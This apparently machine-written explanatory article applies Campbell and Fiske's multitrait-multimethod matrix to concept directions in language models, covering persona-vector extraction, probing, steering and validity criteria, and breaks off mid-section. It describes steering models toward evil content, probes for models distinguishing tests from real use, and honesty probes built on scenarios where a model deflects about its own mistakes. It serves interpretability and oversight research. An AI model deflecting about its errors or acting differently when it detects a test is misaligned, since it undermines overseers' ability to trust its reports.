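# Multitrait-multimethod analysis of concept directions in neural networks

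## Concept directions and the problem of what they measure

A concept direction is a vector, or list of numbers, that researchers take to represent a concept such as honesty, sycophancy or fear inside a neural network. Multitrait-multimethod analysis is a procedure for checking whether a measure captures the concept it is named after. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced it in psychology for measures of differences between people. To apply it to a network, researchers obtain directions for several concepts by several methods and compare them. Directions for the same concept obtained by different methods should resemble each other, and more closely than directions for different concepts obtained by the same method.

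### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. The intermediate numbers that the network computes are called its activations.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, write the step from one layer to the next as

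$$h' = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector for one token at layer $\ell$. Attention (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, the feed-forward network (MLP) processes the token's own vector, and LN rescales the vectors before each of these operations. The running total is the residual stream, which *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines as the sum of the token's input vector and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to a given layer.

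In the models discussed here, this vector has several thousand entries. If we treat each entry as a coordinate, every token is a point in a space with that many dimensions, called activation space. A concept direction is an arrow in that space, and researchers hope that texts with more of the concept lie further along it.

### Making a direction from contrasting prompts

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) gives a method for finding persona vectors that several later projects reuse. A persona vector is a trait direction, meaning a concept direction whose concept is a disposition to behave in some way. Anthropic applied the method to two open models and concentrated on evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts).

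To extract a direction for "evil", researchers start with the trait's name and a short description. A language model turns these into pairs of system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair brings the trait out and the other suppresses it. One prompt in *Steering at the Source* (2026) tells the model to show evil intentions, "focusing on harming people and causing suffering", while neutral prompts tell it to avoid suggestions that could do harm.

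The model under study then answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.

Some answers do not follow their prompt, so another language model scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used five pairs of system prompts and 400 answers from a small Llama model. It kept answers to trait-eliciting prompts only if they scored above 50, and answers to trait-suppressing prompts only if they scored below 50.

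The last step is arithmetic. Researchers record the residual stream at one layer for every token of an answer and average over the tokens, which leaves one vector per answer. They then subtract one group's average from the other's. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this difference in means as

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)}$$

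where $S^+$ is the set of answers that show the trait, $S^-$ the set that do not, and $a_\ell^{(i)}$ the averaged activation for answer $i$ at layer $\ell$. Researchers usually repeat the calculation at many layers and keep the layer whose direction changes the model's behaviour most.

### Reading and steering

A direction has two uses, the first of which is reading. A researcher takes the activation $h$ from a new text and computes its projection onto the direction, $v \cdot h$, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. A high value means that the activation lies far along the direction. The projection at the last token of a prompt can be computed before the model writes anything, and Anthropic found that the evil direction was already active there when an evil answer was about to follow.

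Researchers usually measure how well a direction reads a concept by its AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept has a higher projection onto the direction than a random text without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The sycophancy directions of Vennemeyer and colleagues scored above 0.9.

The second use is steering, which means adding the direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

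$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. For evil, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes slightly less ethical advice at $\alpha = 0.5$, suggestions of manipulation and deception at 1.5, and extreme content at 2.5. Anthropic offered such results as validation, arguing that they show the direction causally affects the model's character.

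A direction that works well for reading a concept may not work well for steering, and the best vector for each use can differ even when both carry the same label. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous range of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment, from a vector tuned to separate the two classes of text to the difference in means. They tested three models at ten depths each. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference in means than the best directions for reading were.

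### Why a good score leaves the label open

The difference in means contains everything that differs, on average, between the two sets of answers. Suppose that each answer's activation is a sum of components $u_k$, such as malice, rudeness, length and tone, and that answer $i$ contains the amount $s_k^{(i)}$ of component $k$. Subtracting the averages then gives

$$v = \sum_k \left(\bar{s}_k^{\,+} - \bar{s}_k^{\,-}\right) u_k$$

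where the bars stand for averages over $S^+$ and $S^-$. A component drops out only if the two sets contain the same amount of it. The judge's filter removes answers that lack malice, but it does nothing to balance the other components.

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "measurement by renaming" for naming a geometric quantity after a concept without evidence that it measures the concept. The paper discusses embeddings, vectors that summarise whole documents, which social scientists use to measure qualities such as novelty. These vectors mix the quality of interest with topic, style and length, and the same objection applies to activations.

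In a hypothetical example, a researcher extracts a "sycophancy" direction from a model's answers under system prompts that ask for either flattery or frankness. Projecting 100 new answers, half from each kind of prompt, onto this direction classifies 96 of them correctly. The direction may track deference to the user, but it may instead track badness in general, since flattery is a fault, or only a gushing style of writing. All three interpretations predict this result, so distinguishing them requires testing the direction on other texts.

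| Text | Deference | General badness | Gushing style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers under the flattering prompts | high | high | high |
| A cold insult | low | high | low |
| A warm, effusive correction of the user's mistake | low | low | high |
| A curt "yes, you're right" to a false claim | high | high | low |

Steering with the direction would not establish what it measures either, because a judge scoring for sycophancy will probably also give higher scores to a model that gushes or gives worse answers of every kind.

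Labels have gone wrong in this way in research on "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually find directions for it with a linear probe, a classifier that learns a direction from labelled activations. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts of matched length. The probe labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the user prompts.

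Devbunova then had a language model rewrite user prompts as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems. The probe labelled 94.5% of these as tests. Rewriting prompts in an academic tone without these formats had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout.

A second probe, trained on data in which layout and purpose varied independently, mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten prompts. It also labelled all the conversational "test" prompts correctly, but that result is harder to interpret. Those prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, which Devbunova treats as a rough stand-in, and the probe may have learned only to identify the dataset. This uncertainty does not affect the finding that the first probe failed.

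Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found a similar problem with steering. A direction that lowers a model's agreement with users' opinions may suppress sycophancy, push every answer towards "no", or weaken agreement in general by amounts that vary with the topic. The usual test cannot distinguish these effects because it measures only agreement that should fall. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of 25 topics, such as cats versus dogs and a flat versus a round Earth, and steered it with the difference in means between disagreeing and agreeing answers.

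Agreement on topics where the model had endorsed both sides fell by 89% from a baseline of 93%, and agreement with true statements fell by 14% from a baseline of 96%. Under a neutral prompt and at half the steering strength, agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%. Buchan concluded that the direction represents agreement in general. The evidence comes from one model, and steering had too little effect on a second, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to repeat the test.

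The choice of layer may be part of the explanation. Vennemeyer and colleagues extracted separate directions for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise of the user. They compared these by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In their main model, the similarity between the two agreement directions was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 but had fallen to about 0.07 by layer 25, and steering could change one kind of agreement with little effect on the other. Buchan steered at layer 8, though the unwanted effect also appeared at layer 16. The praise direction's similarity to both agreement directions stayed below 0.2 throughout, so two research groups could publish "sycophancy" directions that are almost unrelated.

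Weak steering does not show that a direction's label is wrong. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports tests with directions for 53 mathematical concepts. In the smaller of two models, adding a concept's direction moved the internal reading of that concept the right way for 36 of the 53, but the concept's name appeared at most 0.01 times per 100 words with or without steering.

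### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they measure a construct, a quality such as anxiety or intelligence that they cannot observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses this difficulty. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test's scores as a measure of the construct in its name.

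Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* describes Campbell and Fiske's contribution as partly practical, because they gave researchers a procedure for a question that earlier work had treated in theory. They divided the evidence into convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of one trait agree. If someone scores as shy on a questionnaire, their friends should tend to describe them as shy too. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different traits are distinguishable. If a shyness questionnaire ranks people exactly as a sadness questionnaire does, it has not isolated shyness.

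Questionnaires also show why the two kinds of evidence are needed together. Some people tick "agree" whatever the statement, which raises their scores for both shyness and sadness. The resulting similarity between the scores is a method effect, because it comes from how the traits were measured rather than from the traits themselves. Repeating the questionnaire will not expose this effect, because people tend to repeat the habit each time.

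Directions for different concepts can share a component that comes from the prompts used to extract them. In *Steering at the Source*, every trait-eliciting prompt begins by telling the model that it is an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating assistant, and every neutral prompt begins by telling it that it is a helpful one. Subtracting the neutral activations from the trait-eliciting ones can therefore leave a component for "not the usual helpful assistant" in all three directions. Such a component seems to exist. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarises work by Lu and colleagues, who extracted directions for more than 275 characters, from engineers to tricksters, and found that they varied most in how closely they resembled the default assistant.

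For directions, a method is the combination of the calculation, the kind of text that supplies the activations, and the layer. The researcher in the invented example could add evil as a second trait and short stories as a second kind of text, which makes four directions. Suppose the two sycophancy directions, one from system prompts and one from stories, have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The researcher would compare this with the similarity between the sycophancy and evil directions from system prompts.

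Multitrait-multimethod analysis centres on comparing two figures: the agreement between directions for the same trait found by different methods, and the agreement between directions for different traits found by the same method. If the first is 0.6 and the second is 0.3, the trait contributes more to the similarity than the method does, as the label requires. If both are 0.6, general badness could explain them. If the second is 0.8, the prompts matter more than the traits. Campbell and Fiske's full criteria require more than this comparison, which would not detect that a direction tracks a gushing style if flatterers also gush in the stories. The methods therefore have to differ in the features that might mislead.

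The design therefore needs at least two traits and two methods, as Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* specifies. With only one trait, we can't compare the 0.6 with anything. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil directions from character descriptions, dialogues and narratives. Steering with these directions raised the judge's evil score by an average of 12.8, 9.9 and 12.2 points, respectively, from a baseline of 1.6. This is convergent evidence, but the comparison covered only evil, and a direction for impoliteness might also have raised the evil score. The evil and impoliteness directions shifted in parallel during training, and the researchers suspect that the two traits' representations are intertwined.

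Researchers who use only one method can learn that two directions differ without learning what either measures. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes ten directions that Feng and colleagues made with the persona-vector recipe, for the high and low ends of five personality dimensions. Opposite ends pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of -0.843 between outgoing and solitary, and directions from different dimensions had little in common. But differences in vocabulary between the ten sets of prompts could produce much the same pattern.

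## The Campbell-Fiske matrix and how it is read

In 1959, most published evidence about psychological tests was of two kinds. Some researchers measured one trait by two methods and reported how well the results agreed. Others measured several traits by one method and reported how the traits were related. Campbell and Fiske argued that neither kind of evidence alone shows how much of a score comes from the method. The comparisons of evil directions and of personality directions described above are of the same two kinds.

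### Tests that correlate too highly

Campbell and Fiske measured agreement by correlation, which runs from -1 to 1. Two tests correlate at 1 if their scores rise together in exact proportion from person to person, and at 0 if the scores show no tendency to rise or fall together. A negative correlation means that people who score high on one test tend to score low on the other.

A low correlation between two tests of the same trait is an obvious sign of a problem. Campbell and Fiske added that a test can also fail because it correlates too highly with tests of other traits. Anyone who proposes a new trait assumes that it differs from the traits psychologists already measure, and that difference needs checking too.

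Their classic case is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which Robert Thorndike compared in 1936 with a test of general mental alertness. Both tests had subtests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The three social intelligence subtests had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another, 0.33 with mental alertness subtests of a different type, and 0.42 with those of the same type. On average, a social intelligence subtest therefore predicted mental alertness scores better than it predicted other social intelligence scores. The results did not support treating social intelligence as a separate trait.

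Campbell and Fiske explained such results by describing every test as a "trait-method unit". A test combines content intended to represent a trait with a procedure that could also be used to measure other traits, and people's scores depend on both. The same applies to laboratory animals. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the researcher measured both with an activity wheel. This was about as high as the correlations between repeated measurements of hunger (0.83) and of thirst (0.92). Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box, where a rat must cross a barrier to reach a goal.

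The example also shows how reliability differs from validity. Campbell and Fiske defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between two attempts to measure it by methods as different as possible. Most real comparisons fall between these extremes.

### The layout of the matrix

A multitrait-multimethod matrix contains the correlation between every pair of trait-method units. Campbell and Fiske took one of their best examples from an assessment of 124 first-year students of clinical psychology. Each student rated themselves and three teammates they had lived with for six days, and the assessment staff rated every student. The three methods are therefore self-ratings, teammate ratings and staff ratings. The matrix below shows three of the study's 22 traits.

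| | Staff: assertive | Staff: cheerful | Staff: serious | Team: assertive | Team: cheerful | Team: serious | Self: assertive | Self: cheerful | Self: serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: assertive | (0.89) | | | | | | | | |
| Staff: cheerful | *0.37* | (0.85) | | | | | | | |
| Staff: serious | *-0.24* | *-0.14* | (0.81) | | | | | | |
| Team: assertive | **0.71** | 0.35 | -0.18 | (0.82) | | | | | |
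| Team: cheerful | 0.39 | **0.53** | -0.15 | *0.37* | (0.76) | | | | |
| Team: serious | -0.27 | -0.31 | **0.43** | *-0.15* | *-0.19* | (0.70) | | | |
| Self: assertive | **0.48** | 0.31 | -0.22 | **0.46** | 0.36 | -0.15 | | | |
| Self: cheerful | 0.17 | **0.42** | -0.10 | 0.09 | **0.24** | -0.25 | *0.23* | | |
| Self: serious | -0.04 | -0.13 | **0.22** | -0.04 | -0.11 | **0.31** | *-0.05* | *-0.12* | |

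The values in brackets are reliabilities. The study gave none for the self-ratings, so those brackets are empty.

The values in bold are correlations between different methods' measurements of the same trait. For example, staff ratings and teammate ratings of assertiveness correlate at 0.71. Within the block for each pair of methods, these values form a diagonal that Campbell and Fiske called the validity diagonal. They called the correlations monotrait-heteromethod values.

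The values in italics are correlations between different traits measured by the same method, such as the 0.37 between the staff's ratings of assertiveness and of cheerfulness. Campbell and Fiske called each group of these values a heterotrait-monomethod triangle.

The remaining values are correlations between different traits measured by different methods. They lie in the heterotrait-heteromethod triangles on either side of each validity diagonal. The values differ between the two triangles in a block. For example, staff ratings of assertiveness correlate at 0.39 with teammates' ratings of cheerfulness, while staff ratings of cheerfulness correlate at 0.35 with teammates' ratings of assertiveness.

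With $t$ traits and $m$ methods, the number of values of each kind, leaving out the reliabilities, is

$$\text{same trait: } \frac{t\,m(m-1)}{2}, \qquad \text{same method: } \frac{m\,t(t-1)}{2}, \qquad \text{neither: } \frac{t(t-1)\,m(m-1)}{2}$$

Three traits and three methods give 9, 9 and 18 values.

### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske first required correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait to be significantly above zero and large enough to justify further study. Meeting this requirement is the evidence for convergent validity. With 124 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.18 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. All nine values in bold pass, although the 0.22 correlation between staff and self-ratings of seriousness is weak.

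The other three criteria concern discriminant validity. One is that a same-trait correlation should exceed the different-trait correlations in its row and column of the same cross-method block, which are between measures that share neither trait nor method. The comparison can use absolute values, because reverse-scoring a trait changes the sign of a correlation but not its strength.

For assertiveness as rated by staff and teammates, the value of 0.71 easily exceeds the neighbouring values of 0.39, -0.27, 0.35 and -0.18. Cheerfulness as rated by teammates and by the students themselves fails because its value of 0.24 is lower than the correlation of 0.36 between teammates' ratings of cheerfulness and students' ratings of their own assertiveness. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this criterion, though they admitted it might seem too obvious to state.

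A stricter criterion requires each same-trait cross-method value to exceed the different-trait within-method values involving the same measures. Assertiveness passes for every pair of raters, since its lowest same-trait value is 0.46 and its highest within-method value is 0.37. Cheerfulness fails for teammates and self-ratings because its same-trait value of 0.24 is below the 0.37 between teammates' ratings of cheerfulness and assertiveness. Seriousness narrowly fails for staff and self-ratings because its same-trait value is 0.22 and a within-method value is 0.24 in absolute value. Campbell and Fiske thought that measures probably usually fail this criterion in research on individual differences.

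The last criterion is that the traits should be related in the same way whichever methods are used. In this matrix, assertiveness and cheerfulness correlate positively in all three within-method triangles and all six cross-method triangles, and both correlate negatively with seriousness in all nine. Campbell and Fiske also checked the pattern across all 22 traits, which form 231 pairs. They found that the pairs' correlations in teammates' ratings correlated at 0.84 with those in self-ratings.

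Other traits in the study did worse. Staff ratings of "unshakable poise" correlated at 0.20 with teammates' ratings of poise but at 0.38 with teammates' ratings of cheerfulness. Of the 22 traits, 13 had same-trait values significantly above the neighbouring values in the matrix for all three pairs of raters. This count is rough because the significance test assumed the comparisons were independent, which Campbell and Fiske called dubious.

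If two methods of measuring a trait disagree, both may be poor, or one may measure something else, in which case its high correlations with other traits may suggest what it is. Or the trait may not be a single thing, and each method brings out a different tendency. If the methods agree and the measure passes the other criteria, we have learned only that the trait differs from the others in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske gave the example of social poise, which would probably be easy to tell apart from an interest in art but also needs to be distinguished from leadership.

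### Halo effects in ratings

The best-known method effect in ratings is the halo effect. *Procedures in employment psychology* describes it as a judge's tendency to let a general attitude towards a person influence ratings of specific abilities. The book reports Edward Thorndike's figures for 137 aviation cadets rated by one judge. Ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character.

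Thorndike inferred a halo effect because such correlations seemed too high to be true. Campbell and Fiske thought this inference was uncertain, since intelligent cadets may really be better leaders. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a second method that the judge's attitude does not affect.

Campbell and Fiske found such a comparison in a study by Mayo, who measured intelligence and effort in 166 people by both peer ratings and objective measures. The peer ratings of the two traits correlated at 0.66, but the objective measures correlated at only 0.10. If intelligent people tried much harder, the objective measures should have correlated strongly too, so much of the 0.66 probably came from the raters.

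The ratings still contained some information about the traits. Rated and measured intelligence correlated at 0.46, and rated and measured effort at 0.40. But measured effort also correlated at 0.46 with rated intelligence, so ratings of intelligence predicted measured effort slightly better than ratings of effort did. Campbell and Fiske called the evidence for validity ambiguous.

The failure was much clearer in an older study of schoolchildren. Children's ratings of their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but each rating correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16.

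Adults rating employees show the same problem less severely. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, describe a study in which five raters scored employees on four aspects of performance. Ratings of the same aspect by different raters correlated at 0.42 on average, and ratings of different aspects by the same rater at 0.52. When both the rater and the aspect differed, the average was 0.29. Sharing a rater therefore raised the correlation more than sharing an aspect of performance did.

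But if every rater likes the same people, the halo also raises correlations between different raters' ratings and can look like a real relation between the traits.

### Objections to the criteria

One of the three main criticisms that Schmitt and Stults report is that Campbell and Fiske gave no way to calculate how well a matrix meets their criteria. Counting failures gives the same weight to seriousness, which missed by 0.02, as to cheerfulness, which missed by 0.13. With 124 people, a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. Trochim compares reading a matrix to a doctor reading an X-ray and considers the need for judgement a strength, but he accepts that two researchers could reasonably reach different conclusions.

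Campbell and Fiske chose not to offer a summary statistic. They wanted researchers to use the matrix to improve their tests by identifying which methods to replace and which concepts to define more sharply. This approach makes sense while a test is in development, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust a finished one.

Another criticism is that measures differ in reliability. Random error lowers a measure's correlations, so a same-trait value can be low because one measure is noisy. The other measure may then seem to reflect mostly its method, even if it measures the trait well. In the study of schoolchildren, the word-association test of courtesy had a reliability of only 0.28. Even if it had measured the same quality as the classmates' ratings, the two could hardly have correlated above 0.48. They actually correlated at 0.13, so random error explains only part of the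 low value. Later researchers proposed correcting the correlations for unreliability.

The criteria also work best when the methods are unrelated, which they often are not. In the assessment of psychology students, the staff saw the self-ratings and the teammates' ratings before making their own, which may be one reason staff and teammates agreed so well. Campbell and Fiske argued that a bias common to two methods raises all the correlations between them, including those for different traits. If a same-trait correlation is well above those different-trait correlations, it is therefore still evidence for the trait. But the shared bias also makes it easier for the same-trait correlation to exceed the within-method correlations, so a measure can pass that comparison only because of the bias.

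Campbell and Fiske illustrated the difficulty with a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. Scores on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.61 for mechanical knowledge and 0.51 for electrical knowledge. The correlations were still 0.49 and 0.45 when both the subject and the kind of question differed. This may be because people with workshop experience know more about both subjects. But all the questions were multiple-choice, so it may also be because some people are better at such tests or try harder. The matrix doesn't show which explanation is right, and Campbell and Fiske concluded that researchers would need less similar methods and less closely related traits.

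### Latent correlations and formal tests

Many researchers turned to factor models, which divide scores into trait and method components. Marsh found in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data* that these models often gave ill-defined solutions. Some later argued that such models had made the original criteria unnecessary, but Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. They keep Campbell and Fiske's comparisons but apply them to latent correlations, which estimate how strongly two traits would correlate if the measures contained no random error.

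To estimate a latent correlation, researchers ask several questions about each trait. A statistical model treats what the answers share as the trait and the rest as error specific to each question. Researchers can then calculate the difference between two correlations, or between two averages of correlations, and its standard error, instead of counting passes and failures.

Marsh and colleagues tried this on data from 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. The five traits were self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject), intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, achievement and aspirations. They used five school subjects in place of methods: mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science and biology. Their worked example compared self-concept in mathematics with self-concept in physics, and used extrinsic motivation as the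 different trait.

| Comparison | Worked example | Average over all traits and subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different subjects | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Amount above different traits in different subjects | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Amount above different traits in the same subject | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The standard errors were 0.015 or less, so even the difference of 0.04 was statistically significant. But an average can hide large failures. Self-concept in one subject had an average correlation of only 0.34 with self-concept in another, while self-concept and intrinsic motivation in the same subject correlated at 0.77. The worked example passes because it uses extrinsic motivation. In mathematics, self-concept correlated at 0.35 with extrinsic motivation but at 0.69 with intrinsic motivation, well above the 0.51.

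The choice of school subjects as the second factor also shows that what counts as a "trait" or a "method" depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether attitudes to mathematics correlate with one another would treat mathematics as the trait, and the advantage of 0.16 in the worked example would become a shortfall of 0.16. Campbell and Fiske made the same swap with the social intelligence data, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social and abstract content as the methods. The correlations for comprehension and vocabulary then exceeded the neighbouring correlations, but the one for memory did not.

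Latent correlations deal with the first two criticisms better than with the problem of related methods. Marsh and colleagues allowed for similar question wording, but a student who is confident about everything will still give higher ratings in every subject. That confidence is consistent, so the model does not remove it as random error. The correction for error was also incomplete, because achievement and aspirations each had only one measure per subject.

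### An application to language-model outputs

Researchers already use Campbell and Fiske's criteria to study what language models write. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, studied models that play a particular person, or persona, and stand in for human users when developers train and test assistants. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a persona that describes itself as assertive also behaves assertively.

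The study used three methods to measure six personality traits: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. In the first, the persona rated itself on a questionnaire. In the second, it chose between courses of action in 30 situations, with a fixed score for each choice. In the third, it gave free-form answers to 18 questions, and another language model scored them from 1 to 5.

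The main test used 75 personas: 40 fictional characters and 35 real public figures. Four models played each persona from five kinds of description, ranging from a name alone to an explicit list of traits. For each of the 20 combinations of model and description type, Zhang and colleagues correlated scores across the 75 personas, which took the place of the people in a psychological study. Six traits and three pairs of methods gave 18 tests per combination, or 360 in all.

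The same-trait cross-method correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of the tests. It exceeded the different-trait cross-method values in 79% and the different-trait within-method values in 71%. All three conditions held in 68%. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for Campbell and Fiske's remaining criterion, that the relations between traits should follow the same pattern throughout the matrix.

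Same-trait correlations averaged 0.73, but the measures distinguished some traits better than others. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met all three conditions in every test. For creative imagination, same-trait correlations exceeded the different-trait cross-method values in only 33% of tests and the within-method values in 18%. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the trait's apparent consistency to the methods. Its similarity to intellectual curiosity may help explain the low pass rates, since both are aspects of open-mindedness in the questionnaire and closely related traits are hard to separate by any method.

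Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with personas based on real conversations between users and chatbots. All three conditions held in 75% of tests on one collection of conversations and 63% on another. Respectfulness and emotional volatility again passed every test, so the differences between traits do not seem to depend on the choice of famous personas.

These methods are not fully independent, because the same model fills in the questionnaire, chooses the actions and writes the answers. A bias that affects all three in the same way would make the methods agree too closely, and Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot rule this out. The 360 tests also reuse the same 75 personas, so they provide less evidence than 360 separate experiments would.

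Zhang and colleagues studied only outputs and did not record activations or extract directions. A model could be consistently assertive without having a single direction that represents assertiveness. Testing whether an "assertiveness" direction is labeled correctly would require a matrix built from directions themselves or from projections of activations onto them.

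## Choosing traits, extraction methods, prompt sources and layers

Most parts of Campbell and Fiske's design have a counterpart when the measures are concept directions.

| Psychological tests | Concept directions |
|---|---|
| Trait, such as cheerfulness | Concept, such as sycophancy |
| Method, such as staff ratings | A combination of extraction method, prompt source and layer |
| People | Texts |
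| A person's score | The projection of a text's activation onto a direction |
| Correlation over people | Score correlation over texts, or cosine similarity between two directions |
| Repeating a test | Extracting a direction again from a fresh sample of prompts |

Cosine similarity has no real equivalent in psychology, because it compares two measures directly, without scoring any people or texts. A matrix of cosines describes one model, so researchers have to repeat the analysis on other models to learn whether a result generalizes.

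The match is loosest for the method, because staff ratings and self-ratings are separate procedures, while two methods of finding directions can differ in one part and share the rest. A difference in means and a linear probe count as two methods even if both use the same activations, taken from the same stories at layer 16. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between methods that share nothing.

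### Traits

A matrix can expose a mislabelled direction only if it contains a trait that the mistaken interpretation would resemble. The sycophancy direction in the invented example above might track deference, badness in general or a gushing style. To test for badness, the matrix needs another bad trait with different content, such as malice. To test for gushing, it needs a good trait with a similar style, such as warmth. A set of six traits could include these pairs:

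| Pair | Goodness | Content | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and malice | Both bad | Different | High similarity: the directions may track badness |
| Warmth and curiosity | Both good | Different | High similarity: they may track goodness |
| Sycophancy and warmth | Opposite | Similar style | High similarity: they may track style |
| Malice and curiosity | Opposite | Different | Strongly negative similarity: they may track a scale from good to bad |
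| Rudeness and impoliteness | Both bad | Almost the same | Low similarity: the method may be noisy |

The near-synonyms, rudeness and impoliteness, are a check on the method because their directions should be almost the same. If they are no more similar than the directions for sycophancy and malice, the method is either too noisy or too sensitive to the wording of the trait's name. Researchers should leave the near-synonyms out of the tests of discriminant validity, because a good measure would not separate them.

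Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used similar principles to choose 53 traits across four domains, including a clinician's manner and an AI agent's behaviour. Each domain mixes desirable and undesirable traits, and the traits within it are distinct concepts even when they are related.

A psychologist who had not seen the steering results marked seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. Ratings like these let researchers decide which traits are good before they look at any directions. The list also includes empathy and excessive validation, a useful pair because they are similar in content but one is desirable and the other undesirable.

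Both models that Zeng and colleagues tested in the same study, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, already showed six of the seven desirable traits strongly without steering, but none of the undesirable ones. Prompts that suppress good traits or elicit bad ones therefore probably change the models' behaviour more than the opposite prompts do. If so, directions for good traits would point partly towards the models' usual behaviour, and directions for bad traits partly away from it.

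In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that fits this account. They extracted directions for 240 traits and identified the line along which they varied most. Traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm lay at one end, and traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter lay at the other.

Some traits may be impossible to extract. When the system prompt contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, so there were no evil answers to average over. Zeng and colleagues took an evil direction from a fine-tuned version of the model and found that it also worked in the original. In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, however, that direction would come from a different method than the other traits' directions. Rewording the prompts for every trait or leaving the cell empty would be cleaner.

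Data from people can help predict which directions should be similar. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires with 16 subscales, such as loneliness and satisfaction with life. They extracted a direction for each subscale and compared the cosines between directions with the correlations between the students' subscale scores. The two sets of values correlated at 0.66 in Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, but at no more than 0.14 in any model without instruction training.

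The directions could still be right despite a poor match, because a model may not organise traits as students do. In the small models, a low figure is also weak evidence because the directions were too unreliable.

### Difference in means and linear probes

The difference in means depends on how well the two sets of texts match in everything except the trait. The simplest version, Activation Addition, subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026), so any accidental difference between the prompts becomes part of the direction.

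Hsu and colleagues used randomisation to balance the sets. For each subscale, they gave its items the maximum answer in one condition and the minimum in the other, and filled in the remaining items at random. The model then answered 20 open-ended questions. The random answers should mostly cancel in the subtraction, though with only ten random sets of answers, some differences will remain.

A linear probe uses the same kind of labelled activations but is trained to find the direction that best separates the two groups. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built an honesty probe from 50 scenarios. In each, the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answers under two system prompts that differ only in whether they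 end by telling it to report truthfully or to deflect.

The researchers averaged the activations over each answer and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an answer with activation $h$ is honest:

$$P(\text{honest} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

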